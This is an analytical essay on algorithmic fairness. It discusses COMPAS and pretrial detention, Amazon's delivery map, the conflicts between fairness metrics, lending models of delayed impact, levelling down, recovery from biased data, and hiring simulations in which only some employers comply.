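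In other cases, comparing groups does reveal a structural problem. In 2016 Amazon chose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery, saying it based the choice on cost and efficiency. Narayanan reports an investigation which found that those neighbourhoods were home to a share of white residents more than double the share of Black residents. He infers that segregation, income differences and shopping patterns had shaped the data. The comparison showed a gap that Amazon's cost calculations would have missed, but it could not determine how much of the country's past injustice Amazon ought to remedy.

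### COMPAS without the disparity

ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS compared the risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what the defendants later did. It found gaps between Black and white defendants in both false positives and false negatives. Kasirzadeh reports that, among people who did reoffend, white defendants were more than one and a half times as likely as Black defendants to have a low-risk label. Much of the later debate was about whether these gaps mattered, given that a score meant about the same risk in both groups.

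Narayanan asks whether the use of COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Equal error rates would remove one complaint that defendants could make by comparing themselves with each other, but would not settle what the state owes to any defendant. Detaining people because of their predicted risk means jailing them for crimes they have not committed, and some legal theorists think this fails to respect them as responsible agents. Defendants may also be unable to understand or challenge their scores. People other than defendants have reasons to object too, because imprisonment affects whole neighbourhoods and a risk tool may delay deeper reform of the courts.

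Narayanan cites a study of pretrial detention, though he takes no side on the issue. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even short periods in jail do grave harm, so only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention. They concluded that no existing risk tool could identify people who met that standard. Hypothetical choices are an uncertain measure of what jail is like. But the argument applies to defendants of every race, and equalising error rates would not address it.

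Detention may also increase the risk it is supposed to control. Zhang cites a 2018 study that followed defendants for two years after arrest. Defendants detained for at least three days were more likely to be arrested again than those released sooner, even after the researchers controlled for initial risk. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2024) argue in *Making a Murderer* that tools such as COMPAS may cause some of the reoffending they predict. If a high score leads to detention, and detention leads to a later crime, a check of the tool's accuracy would count the prediction as correct even though the score contributed to the crime.

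Sabera argues in *Beyond "Fairness"* that punishing people on the basis of predictions violates their right to be treated as individuals, even if the predictions become more accurate and fair. *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* argues that the focus on racial bias in crime-forecasting software has drawn attention away from how society distributes the benefits and burdens of policing, and from whether people consent to that distribution.

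None of these arguments shows that risk tools are worse than the practices they replace. Cash bail keeps people in jail because they cannot pay, and judges make predictions of their own. Narayanan cites a well-known simulation in which using algorithmic predictions let courts jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime and reduced racial disparities. A tool that achieved this would spare many people an unjust detention, even if some of the remaining detentions were unjust. As Anderson put it, "Knowledge of the better does not require knowledge of the best." The results in practice are less clear. Zhang notes that New Jersey halved its pretrial population between 2015 and 2018 after moving to risk tools, but also cites research that found such tools had little effect on detention. A parity metric would not help settle which policy to choose, because it compares groups under a single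 policy.

### A separate justice for predictions

Engineers could reasonably object that they have no authority to abolish pretrial detention or control rents. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) try to define engineers' responsibilities. They argue that predictions are subject to a kind of justice of their own, so people can have moral grounds to criticise a model independently of its downstream effects. They reject both the "maximalist" view that designers should forget abstract criteria and build just societies, and the "minimalist" view that designers should attend only to a model's performance and leave its social costs to policymakers.

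Under their principle, a model is predictively just only if its designers could not improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. One of their examples is exam invigilation software that works less well for people with darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm. Such failures result from existing injustice and help to sustain it, which gives designers a reason to put disadvantaged groups first. A failure is worse if the designers could have avoided it, if its cause is more objectionable, or if a more powerful organisation endorses the model. It is less serious if it has an innocent statistical cause, as in Hedden's example of the coins in two rooms.

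This principle avoids some of the faults of the parity metrics. It is not symmetric, it does not require parity, and applying it requires knowledge of the injustices around the model and the reasons for its errors. A model that recommended refusing parole to everyone would have no gap between groups, but it would fail the principle if its designers could have served disadvantaged defendants better without making anyone else much worse off. The principle captures only part of what is wrong with such a model, however, because a defendant from an advantaged group whose case the model ignores has just as good a complaint.

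Lazar and Stone separate the justice of predictions from the justice of decisions for several reasons. Officials often justify a decision by pointing to the prediction behind it. If designers have already adjusted the prediction to produce the decisions they favour, that justification is circular. Designers could also use their models to pursue political ends without democratic approval. Lazar and Stone therefore recommend that designers test performance over the range of thresholds that a reasonable decision-maker might choose, and leave the choice of threshold to whoever has the authority to make it. They concede that the justice of outcomes and procedures matters more than the justice of predictions.

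This division of labour gives engineers a manageable task, but it protects defendants only if someone with authority does the rest. It may also miss a problem with the predictions themselves. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares a predictive policing algorithm with a camera-based system and argues that statistical metrics, causal metrics and predictive justice cannot fully explain the moral difference between them. It proposes testing whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the relevant injustices. The camera-based system's evidence would be, but the predictive algorithm's would not, which makes it more troubling to punish people on the algorithm's evidence. A model could fail this test even if it performed equally well for every group.

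### A fault in the metric or in its use?

An index of income inequality is not defective for failing to measure poverty. Similarly, a gap of zero is the correct result for the judge who refuses everyone, because the rates are equal, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the judge is fair. Fazelpour and Lipton mostly object to the overuse of metrics, which they accept as diagnostics. So does Narayanan, who accepts them as diagnostics but never as constraints.

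The problem with symmetry lies in how researchers interpret the metric, although it looks more like a fault in the metric itself. The arithmetic of the admissions comparison is harmless as long as the researcher calls the result a gap in representation. Calling the size of the gap an amount of unfairness is wrong because it implies that the two gaps are equally unjust.

Overuse may be hard to avoid, however. Narayanan thinks the metrics appeal to people largely because they are narrow. Computer scientists get a well-defined problem, legal scholars get new questions under established discrimination law, and companies face a less threatening demand than reform of the whole system. Disparities can also provoke public outcry, as ProPublica's figures did, while weak procedural protections often do not, though Narayanan considers them equally serious. He admits it is hard to test whether small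 improvements in fairness delay larger reforms, so the claim that metrics crowd out other concerns is plausible but unproven.

Auditors' conclusions deserve more doubt when they find no gap, because that result may end the inquiry, whereas a gap at least prompts someone to look for a cause. If ProPublica had found equal error rates in Broward County, it might have had no story, and defendants there would still have faced detention based on a forecast.

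## What goes wrong when a decision-maker tries to close the measured gaps?

Suppose an auditor finds a gap and the lender decides to close it. Economists have known since the 1950s that satisfying one more condition of a just society may not make the society more just if other conditions remain unmet.

### The theorem of the second best

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved the theorem in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). An economy reaches its optimum only if several conditions all hold, such as the price of every good equaling the cost of producing one more unit. If one condition cannot hold, the best attainable outcome generally requires departing from the others too. A common example is a monopolist whose factory pollutes. Monopolists restrict output to keep prices high, which is normally wasteful, but here it also limits pollution. If the government cannot control the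 pollution directly, breaking up the monopoly may make people worse off, even though it meets one more condition of the optimum.

An invented formula shows how this could happen to the lender. Let x measure how far employers pay Groups A and B equally for the same work, and let y measure how close the lender comes to approving both groups at the same rate. Both run from 0 to 1, and the value of the result is

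W = 10 − 8(x − y)² − (1 − x)² − (1 − y)²

The best outcome is full equality in both respects, where W is 10. Suppose employers refuse to change, so x stays at 0. If the lender does nothing, W is 8. If it fully equalizes approval rates, W is 1. Its best option is to move a ninth of the way to equal rates, which brings W to about 8.1.

The damage comes from the term 8(x − y)², which represents the harm of lending equally to people whose employers pay them unequally, and who therefore struggle to repay. Without that term, equal approval rates would be an improvement whatever employers did. The theorem shows that we cannot presume that closing a gap helps, but it does not show that closing one is harmful. Whether the effects of equal approval rates depend on injustices that the lender cannot change remains a factual question.

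Fazelpour and Lipton reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They argue that a decision-maker may be able to match an ideal in one respect only by widening the gap in another, and they cite two mathematical results that came out of the COMPAS dispute.

### Why the metrics conflict

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, derived one of these results from an identity that links four quantities. Take a group of N applicants of whom a share p would repay. The lender approves TPR × p × N good borrowers, where TPR is the true positive rate. For every good borrower the lender approves there are (1 − PPV)/PPV bad ones, where PPV is precision. Dividing the number of bad borrowers approved by the number who applied, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

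FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

In the lending table, precision and the true positive rate were both 60% in each group. For Group A, where half would repay, the identity gives a false positive rate of 1 × 2/3 × 0.6, or 40%. For Group B, where 30% would repay, it gives 3/7 × 2/3 × 0.6, or 17%. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the whole difference comes from p/(1 − p), the odds that an applicant would repay. The lender can equalise the false positive rates only by making precision or the true positive rate unequal. The lottery in Group B did this, but reduced precision there to 39%. Apart from approving nobody, the only exception is a lender that never approves a bad borrower, because both false positive rates are then zero.

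In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores, using three conditions. Calibration within groups means, for example, that 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 would repay. Balance for the positive class means that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class means the same for people who would default.

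A few lines of algebra show why these conditions clash. Let x be the average score of a group's repayers and y the average score of its defaulters. If the scores are calibrated, the group's overall average score equals its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p. Rearranging gives

y = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − x)

For the lender's two groups, this is y = 1 − x in Group A and y = 3/7 × (1 − x) in Group B. Balance requires the same x and y in both groups. The two lines meet only at x = 1 and y = 0, where every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0. So all three conditions can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

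A better algorithm cannot remove the conflict unless it predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the conflict remains even if the decision-maker knows the true probability of the outcome for every combination of recorded features. The same conflict applies to judges and loan officers who estimate risk without a computer.

### Does the conflict show that the world is unjust?

Fazelpour and Lipton argue that some readers misinterpreted these theorems as showing that fairness is impossible. They describe the theorems as "simply a frank confirmation" that we do not live in an ideal world. In their view, the figures used in the metrics result from many people's decisions in an unjust society, and the lender controls only its own predictions, so it is unsurprising that changing those predictions cannot end every disparity.

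This reading goes beyond what the theorems show. They depend on unequal base rates and imperfect prediction, whatever caused them. A hospital's cataract test cannot satisfy all three conditions across older and younger patients, because cataracts are more common among older people and no test is perfect, but nobody has wronged either age group. Conversely, if a society's injustices happened to leave base rates equal, the conflict would not arise.

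The cataract case is also a problem for anyone who uses parities as ideals. People would still get cataracts in a perfectly just society, so that society would violate at least one of the parities, and they cannot all be part of the ideal. Fazelpour and Lipton's narrower point therefore still holds. A decision-maker who wants to reduce discrepancies needs some basis for choosing which ones matter, and a list of parities does not provide one.

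In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) blames the conflict on "formal algorithmic fairness", which judges a decision in isolation from the conditions around it. A college that treats applicants with the same grades alike is fair by this standard, even if racial inequality in schools caused grades to differ by race. Green proposes instead reducing the inequalities that exist before a decision and the harm that an unfavorable decision causes. For the lender's applicants, this might mean fairer wages and, for those refused, a cheaper way to borrow.

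If fairer wages made the base rates equal, the conflict the theorems describe would disappear. Gentler consequences for refused applicants would leave it in place but lower the stakes. Green calls both remedies an escape, but only the first is literally one, and it may take decades, during which the lender still has to choose between metrics.

The choice is harder when base rates differ more. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Andrew Bell and colleagues found that, with a small margin of error, many models could satisfy supposedly incompatible metrics at once, even when base rates differed moderately.

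The theorems are only a minor problem for a lender whose groups have similar base rates, but they are a larger one for the lender in the table. Suppose 45 people in Group B would repay, instead of the table's 30, and the lender approves 27 of them along with 20 of the 55 who would default. The true positive rate is then 60%, the false positive rate 36% and precision 57%, all within four points of Group A's figures. With the original 30 repayers, no selection of applicants from Group B can bring all three gaps below ten points while Group A's results stay the same.

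### Parity through proxies

Even a lender that has chosen one metric may close the gap in a way that hurts some of the people it meant to help. Discrimination law often discourages decision-makers from using race or sex directly, so engineers have designed methods that use the protected attribute to train a model but not to apply it. Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley named these methods disparate learning processes in 2018. The resulting model is supposed to satisfy demographic parity without taking the attribute as an input.

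A blind model can raise women's admission rate only by favouring characteristics that women have more often than men, even irrelevant ones such as long hair. Lipton and his colleagues tested this on graduate admissions data from a computer science programme. According to Fazelpour and Lipton, the model used an applicant's subfield as a proxy for gender. It favoured applicants in fields that more women had historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and marked down those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning.

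A hypothetical example shows who can lose from this. Suppose 60 women and 40 men apply in human-computer interaction, and 20 women and 80 men apply in machine learning. The department admits 20% of applicants in the first field and 40% in the second, with the same rate for men and women within each field. Overall, it admits 25% of the women and 33% of the men. If the number of places is fixed and the model can distinguish applicants only by field, the department achieves parity by admitting 30% in each. The number of women admitted then rises from 12 to 18 in human-computer interaction but falls from eight to six in machine learning, where women were already scarcest.

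Fazelpour and Lipton add that such a policy could encourage women to apply only in fields where they are already well represented. This prediction about incentives could not be tested with the admissions data. The loss to women in male-dominated fields is better supported because it follows from how the method works.

Blindness may not prevent the unequal treatment it is meant to prevent. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) proved that for a wide range of group metrics, the best available compromises between fairness and the decision-maker's interests use a separate threshold for each group. A model they trained without the protected attribute still ended up applying different thresholds. If the other features reveal group membership well, a blind model still treats the groups differently. When those features are poor proxies, as subfield is, the model also mistakes which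 group some people belong to, and a woman in machine learning loses out because her application resembles a man's.

### Loans that leave borrowers worse off

Closing a gap in approvals can also harm people after they receive the loan. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank that sees each applicant's credit score and lends to everyone above a threshold. Borrowers who repay gain 75 points on their score, and borrowers who default lose 150. Refused applicants keep the score they had. For someone whose chance of repaying is ρ, the expected change from getting a loan is

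75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

This is positive only if ρ is above two thirds. Below that, a loan damages the borrower's credit on average, even when repayment is slightly more likely than default, because a default hurts the borrower's credit more than a repayment helps it.

In a hypothetical disadvantaged group of 100 loan applicants, 10 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance, and 70 have a 50% chance. A loan changes their scores by an average of +52.5, +7.5 and −37.5 points, respectively. If the bank lends to the safest applicants first and works down, the average score across the whole group changes as follows.

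| Applicants approved | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 10 | +5.25 |
| 30 | +6.75 |
| 34 | +5.25 |
| 48 | 0 |
| 60 | −4.5 |

The group's average score rises most with 30 loans. Between 34 and 48 loans, the score still rises, but by less than it would with ten, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. Beyond 48 loans, the score falls, which they call active harm.

Left to itself, a bank would make the number of loans that maximises its profit. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even, so it makes ten loans and turns away 20 people who would have benefited. Liu and colleagues proved that a profit-maximising bank never causes active harm in this model, although it may lend too little, as long as the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does.

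Now suppose the bank must approve both groups at the same rate, and it would choose to approve 60% of a much larger and richer group. It will set the common rate close to 60%, because most of its profit comes from the richer group. The disadvantaged group's average score then falls by about 4.5 points, and the bank loses money on the extra loans. If the bank would instead have chosen to approve 30% of the richer group, the same rule would have given the disadvantaged group its best possible result. In this example, whether demographic parity helps the disadvantaged group depends on the richer group's finances, even though those finances don't affect what a loan does for a disadvantaged borrower.

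Equal opportunity is often safer in the model because it usually calls for fewer additional loans. But if the bank's ordinary policy already approves a larger share of good borrowers in the disadvantaged group than in the other, equal opportunity can lead it to lend to fewer people in that group. Liu and colleagues found settings in which demographic parity does harm and equal opportunity helps, and others where the reverse is true, so the two can't be ranked in general.

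They then applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing white and Black borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity and unconstrained profit-seeking did not. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the policies lowered it, because the bank lent less to everyone.

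The score distributions and repayment rates are real, but the results also depend on the assumed score changes of +75 for repayment and −150 for default. If a default lowered a score by 75 points instead of 150, a loan would help anyone with a better than even chance of repaying, and 60 loans would raise the average score in the example by 12 points. The assumption that refusal leaves a score unchanged matters as much. If each refused applicant lost 50 points, the group's average score would be about 15 points higher with 60 loans than with ten. Liu and colleagues note that being refused credit can lower a score slightly, but by much less than a default. A credit score is also a narrow measure of welfare, since a loan that damages someone's credit may have paid for an operation.

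Still, the model fills in what the theorem of the second best left open by showing that the effect of equal approval rates depends on how likely people are to repay, and therefore on whatever made repayment harder for them. Liu and colleagues also offer an alternative that does not compare groups. The bank chooses the policy that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. In the example, the bank would make 30 loans if the limit allowed it. The 20 additional loans would cost the bank as much as it earns on ten repaid loans. The bank would need a reasonable forecast of how its loans affect people, which a parity constraint does not require.

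### Levelling down

A parity metric measures the gap between two groups but not how well either is doing. The lender in the table approves 50 people in Group A and 30 in Group B. It could satisfy demographic parity by refusing another 20 people in Group A, which would help nobody in Group B. Philosophers call this levelling down. Derek Parfit made the levelling-down objection famous by pointing out that, if inequality were bad in itself, it would be in one way better if sighted people lost their sight and were no better off than the blind.

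Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell applied the objection to machine learning in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argued that many methods achieve parity by making the better-off group, or every group, worse off, because the methods aim only to reduce a difference. They proposed setting minimum standards of performance for each group and improving the model where it falls short. The lottery in Group B was an especially bad case because it made only the disadvantaged group worse off.

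Whether lowering one group's results is objectionable depends on what the model allocates. If a university has a fixed number of places, admitting fewer people from one group makes room for more from another. But making a cancer test less accurate for men does nothing for women, and it is hard to think of anyone who would want it. Loans fall between these cases, because a bank that refuses a customer in one group may or may not lend the money to someone in the other.

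Levelling down can also happen within a group. Wilms and Heitz found that, under some metrics, the decision-maker's best compromise is to accept people whose chance of success is below a threshold and refuse those above it. For example, a lender whose precision is higher in one group could reduce it by refusing that group's safest applicants. This would improve the metric, but the refused applicants would have good reason to complain. Wilms and Heitz proved that this does not happen with demographic parity, where the best compromises always favour people with a higher chance of success within each group. It can happen with predictive parity, as earlier researchers had shown, and with some measures based on how much people benefit from decisions.

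### When a constraint corrects the records

The harms described so far arise when the measured gap reflects a real difference in people's circumstances. If the gap comes from faulty records, closing it can make a model both fairer and more accurate. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proved this for training data that omits some of the good borrowers in a disadvantaged group, and for data that wrongly lists some of them as defaulters.

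Suppose the two groups are in reality alike in the ways that matter, and the most accurate rule approves the same share of each group and has the same error rate, η, in each. If η is one third, two thirds of the people this rule would approve in the disadvantaged group are good borrowers. If two thirds of the group's good borrowers are then missing from the records, only two good borrowers remain for every three bad ones, even among those the rule would approve. A model trained to make as few errors as possible on these records will refuse the entire group.

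Equal opportunity can prevent this. Good borrowers go missing at random, so the accurate rule still approves the same share of those who remain and still satisfies the constraint. Refusing the whole disadvantaged group no longer pays, because the constraint would force the lender to refuse every good borrower in the other group as well. For the case of missing borrowers, Blum and Stangl proved that the method recovers the accurate rule whenever

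(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β − η] > 0

Here r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population and β is the share of its good borrowers who remain in the data. The first term is the contribution of the reliable records from the larger group, and the second is the contribution of the faulty records. If r is 1/4 and η and β are both 1/3, the left side is about 0.22 and the method works. When both kinds of fault are present, it still works whenever r is at most 1/4 and η is below 1/3, however severe the faults.

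Demographic parity and equalised odds do worse. Demographic parity fails even when the best rule makes no errors. If half of each group would repay, but half of the disadvantaged group's good borrowers are missing from the records, the accurate rule approves a third of the recorded members of that group and half of the other, so demographic parity rules it out. Equalised odds permits the accurate rule when good borrowers are missing, but not when they are mislabelled. A good borrower recorded as a defaulter looks like a false positive when the accurate rule approves them, so the rule appears to treat the groups unequally.

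Blum and Stangl avoid the impossibility theorems by assuming equal base rates. They acknowledge that this assumption may not be realistic in every setting, but cite offences that different groups commit at similar rates even though police arrest them at very different rates. Their result shows that fairness constraints can improve accuracy, but it gives less support for imposing them without asking why a gap exists, because the proof assumes a particular cause. If a lender blamed faulty records for a gap that low wages had caused, it would make loans that people could not repay. Liu and colleagues likewise found that fairness constraints are more likely to help a disadvantaged group if the bank underestimates that group's ability to repay.

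*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) later extended the theory by removing the original assumptions about how the data are distributed. It showed that equal opportunity can recover the most accurate rule from any distribution if that rule is fair and robust and the faults in the data meet certain simple conditions. *On Recovering Fair and Accurate Classifiers with Imperfect Distributions* (Sharma, 2026) compared widely used debiasing methods as the amount of bias in the data varied. In theory, an engineer can implement the best fair rule equally well by changing the data, the training or the thresholds. In the simulations, these approaches gave different results as the bias changed, and some failed to reduce unfairness at all, so knowing the right constraint is not enough to choose a method for imposing it.

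### Effects on later decisions

Since 2018, research on long-term fairness has largely confirmed that a policy can be fair at each decision and still fail or harm a disadvantaged group over time. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) instead asked when a fairer policy turns out better for the lender too.

Their lender minimises (1 − λ) times its own losses plus λ times a measure of unfairness, so only losses count when λ is 0 and only fairness counts when λ is 1. After the lender makes its decisions, borrowers' scores change much as they do in the model of Liu and colleagues, and the same people apply again. Lending to someone at the break-even point costs the lender nothing on average. If that borrower repays, their score rises and they become a profitable customer, and if they default, the lender can refuse them next time. So if refusing a loan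 costs the lender nothing and repayment raises scores, lending slightly below the break-even point reduces its later losses.

Valdrighi and colleagues simulated this with 500,000 applicants drawn from American credit data. They compared two measures of unfairness. The egalitarian measure is the gap between the groups' refusal rates, and the one they call Rawlsian is the refusal rate of the worse-off group. Under both, the lender lowered the score it required of Black applicants. It kept its threshold for white applicants near 600 under the Rawlsian measure, but levelled down under the egalitarian one, raising that threshold to 700 as λ approached 0.4.

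That difference determined whether giving weight to fairness reduced the lender's later losses. When repayment raised a borrower's score by 75 points, a lender using the Rawlsian measure did best by giving fairness some weight. For any weight below about 0.19, some higher weight did at least as well on both later losses and fairness, and better on one of them. A weight of about 0.19 lowered the threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to 580. Under the egalitarian measure, the losses from refusing creditworthy white applicants outweighed the gains, and the lender's later losses were lowest when it ignored fairness. The simulation also took 50 points from everyone the lender refused, a much harsher assumption than that of Liu and colleagues, so the figures are a poor guide to what a real bank would gain.

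A lender's later gains can also come from harm to its borrowers. In another simulation, repayment did not raise a borrower's score, but default still lowered it by 150 points. As the lender gave fairness more weight, it approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, and their scores fell. Its predictions then became more accurate because people who had been borderline were now clearly bad risks, and it correctly refused them. The measured gap in refusals also shrank, so a lender that tracked only accuracy and fairness would have seen both improve while its Black applicants became less able to borrow.

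The lender could detect this only by following what happens to people after its decisions, and could prevent it only by knowing in advance how a loan or a refusal changes someone's prospects. Researchers have designed methods that learn such effects by randomizing some decisions, but Valdrighi and colleagues note the ethical problem in settings such as bail, where this could mean jailing defendants at random.

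## What should one decision-maker do when others do not act fairly?

A lender that knew exactly how its loans affect people would still have to decide how much of the gap between Group A and Group B it should close. Schools, employers or other lenders may have caused the gap, and a fairness metric does not determine who should close it.

Under strict compliance, nearly everyone does what justice requires, so each school, employer and lender needs to know only its own duties. But as Fazelpour and Lipton point out, real lenders can't count on the others to do their part. Even knowing who caused a gap may not settle who should close it. For example, the state may be to blame for poor schools and never act, while a lender that did nothing wrong could help right away.

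### Fair shares and slack

Sahlgren takes three positions on such cases from the philosopher Richard North. To compare them, imagine a town where ten employers each fill ten jobs a year. Suppose justice requires that 30 of the 100 jobs go to people in Group B, and each employer's fair share is three. Five employers each hire only one person from Group B. What should one of the other five do?

If other people's failures don't increase the employer's duty, it should hire three people from Group B. Group B then gets 20 jobs if all five willing employers do the same. If the employer has a duty to take up the slack, it should hire five, and Group B gets its 30 jobs if the other willing employers do too. If other people's failures cancel the employer's duty, it may hire as if it had none.

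Hiring three is fair between employers, but it leaves Group B ten jobs short. Hiring more to make up for the other employers' shortfall meets Group B's claim, though most of the burden falls on people from Group A, who may have wronged nobody. An employer with ten jobs can hire two more people from Group B only by turning away two from Group A. Making up the shortfall also lets the other employers off lightly.

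The view that the duty lapses is most plausible when one firm's effort is useless alone, as with a training certificate that no other firm will recognise. But an employer can't justify throwing away applications from Group B by saying that its rivals do the same, because each of those applicants still has a complaint against that employer. The dispute is about duties to repair disadvantages that others caused, since an employer's duty not to discriminate doesn't depend on what its rivals do.

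### Amazon's delivery map

The example assumed that a fair share was three jobs. Real firms have no such figure, as Amazon's choice of areas for free same-day delivery in 2016 shows. According to GeekWire, Amazon said it had started with postcodes where many people already subscribed to Prime, its membership service, and Bloomberg journalists found no evidence that it had used race. But in cities including Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were less likely to have the service (MIT Technology Review, 2016), even though all members paid the same $99 a year.

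In Boston, Amazon served every postcode bordering Roxbury but not Roxbury itself, where about 59% of residents were Black. Fortune (2016) reported that Amazon called this an "anomaly" and changed its mind after the mayor's office stepped in. Roxbury is the easy part of the case because Amazon was already delivering all around it, and members there were paying full price for a worse service. They had a good complaint that did not depend on any theory of historical injustice.

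It is harder to say what Amazon owed to neighbourhoods that were expensive to reach and had few subscribers. Amazon did not segregate American cities, but Narayanan thinks its cost-minimising method was unjust because it perpetuated existing inequalities. He doubts that scholars can determine how much of the country's past injustice the company should offset. Someone could write a fairness definition to support almost any answer. Narayanan thinks democratic politics, including public debate as well as elections, should settle the question, and that scholars should try to change public opinion.

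This fits what happened in Boston, where press coverage and the mayor's office brought about a change that no metric had. But Narayanan also notes that redistribution is unpopular in the United States. If the majority has neglected its duties to Black Americans, relying on majority opinion lets the people who owe repair decide how much they owe. His answer better explains who may impose a standard on Amazon than what Amazon owes. Amazon also has to decide where to deliver while the public is still debating the question.

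### A simulated job market

What a firm achieves by doing its share also depends on how other firms and applicants behave. Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance*, studied this by simulating a job market with 50 employers. In each round, 1,250 new applicants arrive, each job seeker applies to one employer, and each employer hires ten people. Anyone still without a job after ten rounds leaves the market. Applicants' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in Group A and −0.3 in Group B. Group B makes up 25% of applicants in some runs and 50% in others.

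Non-compliant employers hire the ten applicants with the highest scores. Compliant employers satisfy one of two versions of demographic parity. Under *global parity*, an employer matches each group's share of the whole applicant population, so if 25% of all applicants belong to Group B, then on average 25% of its hires do too. Under *local parity*, an employer matches each group's share of its own applicants, so if 15% of them belong to Group B, then 15% of its hires do too.

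Applicants choose employers in one of three ways. They may choose at random. They may have a slight fixed preference, in which case Group B applicants choose compliant employers with probability 0.55, adjusted for the number of each type of employer, and Group A applicants favour non-compliant employers to the same degree. Or they may adapt, with each group shifting after every round towards the type of employer that accepted more of its members, until its chances of acceptance are the same at both.

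Dai and colleagues measured progress by dividing Group B's hiring rate by Group A's. With no compliant employers, the ratio was about 0.75, and they counted a rise from there to 1 as the full benefit of compliance. They ran ten trials for each number of compliant employers from 0 to 50.

When applicants chose at random, progress was proportional, so 40% compliance brought 40% of the benefit. With a fixed preference, global parity always brought less than a proportional gain. Local parity did better than global parity throughout, and brought more than a proportional gain when Group B was 25% of applicants, but less when it was 50%. The results were most extreme when applicants adapted:

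| Compliant employers match | Group B is 25% of applicants | Group B is 50% of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| The whole population (global parity) | 80% compliance brings about half the benefit | 80% compliance brings no benefit |
| Their own applicants (local parity) | No benefit up to 20% compliance, full parity by about 30% | No benefit up to about 40% compliance, full parity by about 50% |

A rough calculation shows how the benefit of global parity can disappear. When Group B is 25% of applicants, a ratio of 0.75 means it gets two of every ten jobs, whereas parity would give it 2.5. Suppose half the employers adopt global parity. If applicants choose employers at random, the other half still hire two in ten from Group B, and the average rises to 2.25. But if Group B applicants prefer the compliant employers, the others receive fewer applications from Group B and hire fewer of its members.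 If those employers' hires from Group B fall to 1.5 in ten, the average returns to two, and the policy has changed where people in Group B work but not how many are hired.

Under local parity, an employer that attracts more applicants from Group B also hires more of them, and may give them every job it has. Dai and colleagues note that such employers can take on more than their "fair share". In North's terms, they take up the slack. Global parity instead holds each employer to a fixed share.

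When applicants adapted to local parity, the result was segregation, with no applicants from Group B at non-compliant employers. Suppose Group B makes up a quarter of applicants, and a quarter of employers, with a quarter of the jobs, comply. If those employers receive every applicant from Group B and nobody else, the two groups have equal chances of being hired, but no workplace is mixed. This would defeat integration, which Anderson considers the purpose of affirmative action. Global parity also sharply reduced Group B's share of hires at non-compliant employers, but with fixed preferences that share never came close to zero.

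An auditor could easily misjudge these employers. Under global parity, the two types of employer accept the same percentage of their Group B applicants, because adaptive applicants keep moving until their chances are the same everywhere. An auditor who checked only that percentage could not tell them apart, although comparing their hires with the population would reveal the difference. Under local parity, a compliant employer looks perfect if the auditor compares its hires with its own applicants, but it may look badly unbalanced against the population because it hires so many people from Group B. Dai and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine a firm's hiring policy and its competitors as well as its figures.

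### What a toy model can establish

Dai and colleagues say they wanted the simplest model that would capture partial compliance, and that it is not a realistic picture of the labour market. But if 80% compliance doesn't bring 80% of the benefit even in a market this simple, a regulator can't assume it will in a real one.

The model can't predict how much of the benefit real holdouts would block, because the amount changes greatly with the model's assumptions. At 80% compliance, raising Group B's share from 25% to 50% reduced the benefit from half to none. The model also leaves out wages, and the schools and banks whose decisions come before and after hiring. The segregation result has some independent support, since the economist Gary Becker found in 1957, using a different model, that minority workers gather at the least discriminatory firms.

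The non-compliant employers are not necessarily acting in bad faith. Dai and colleagues take no position on whether the difference in scores reflects biased assessment or a real difference in skill that earlier discrimination caused. If the scores are accurate, employers who hire the top scorers may satisfy other fairness metrics, such as equal true positive rates. All 50 employers could be trying to be fair by different definitions, and the results would be the same.

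The simulation gives a real employer reason to look beyond its own hiring figures. Its policy may help the people it hires without helping Group B as a whole, if rivals would have hired them anyway. Persuading those rivals, or supporting a rule that binds all employers, might do more good than making its own policy stricter. Sahlgren similarly suggests that decision-makers and regulators may need to coordinate when some firms won't do their share.

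### When every firm passes its own test

Even full compliance, where every decision-maker acts fairly, may not produce fair outcomes. *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) proved that two advertisers who each behave fairly alone will not necessarily produce fair outcomes when they compete. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (2024) modeled a hiring market and found that one type of candidate can get significantly less than equally able candidates at equilibrium.

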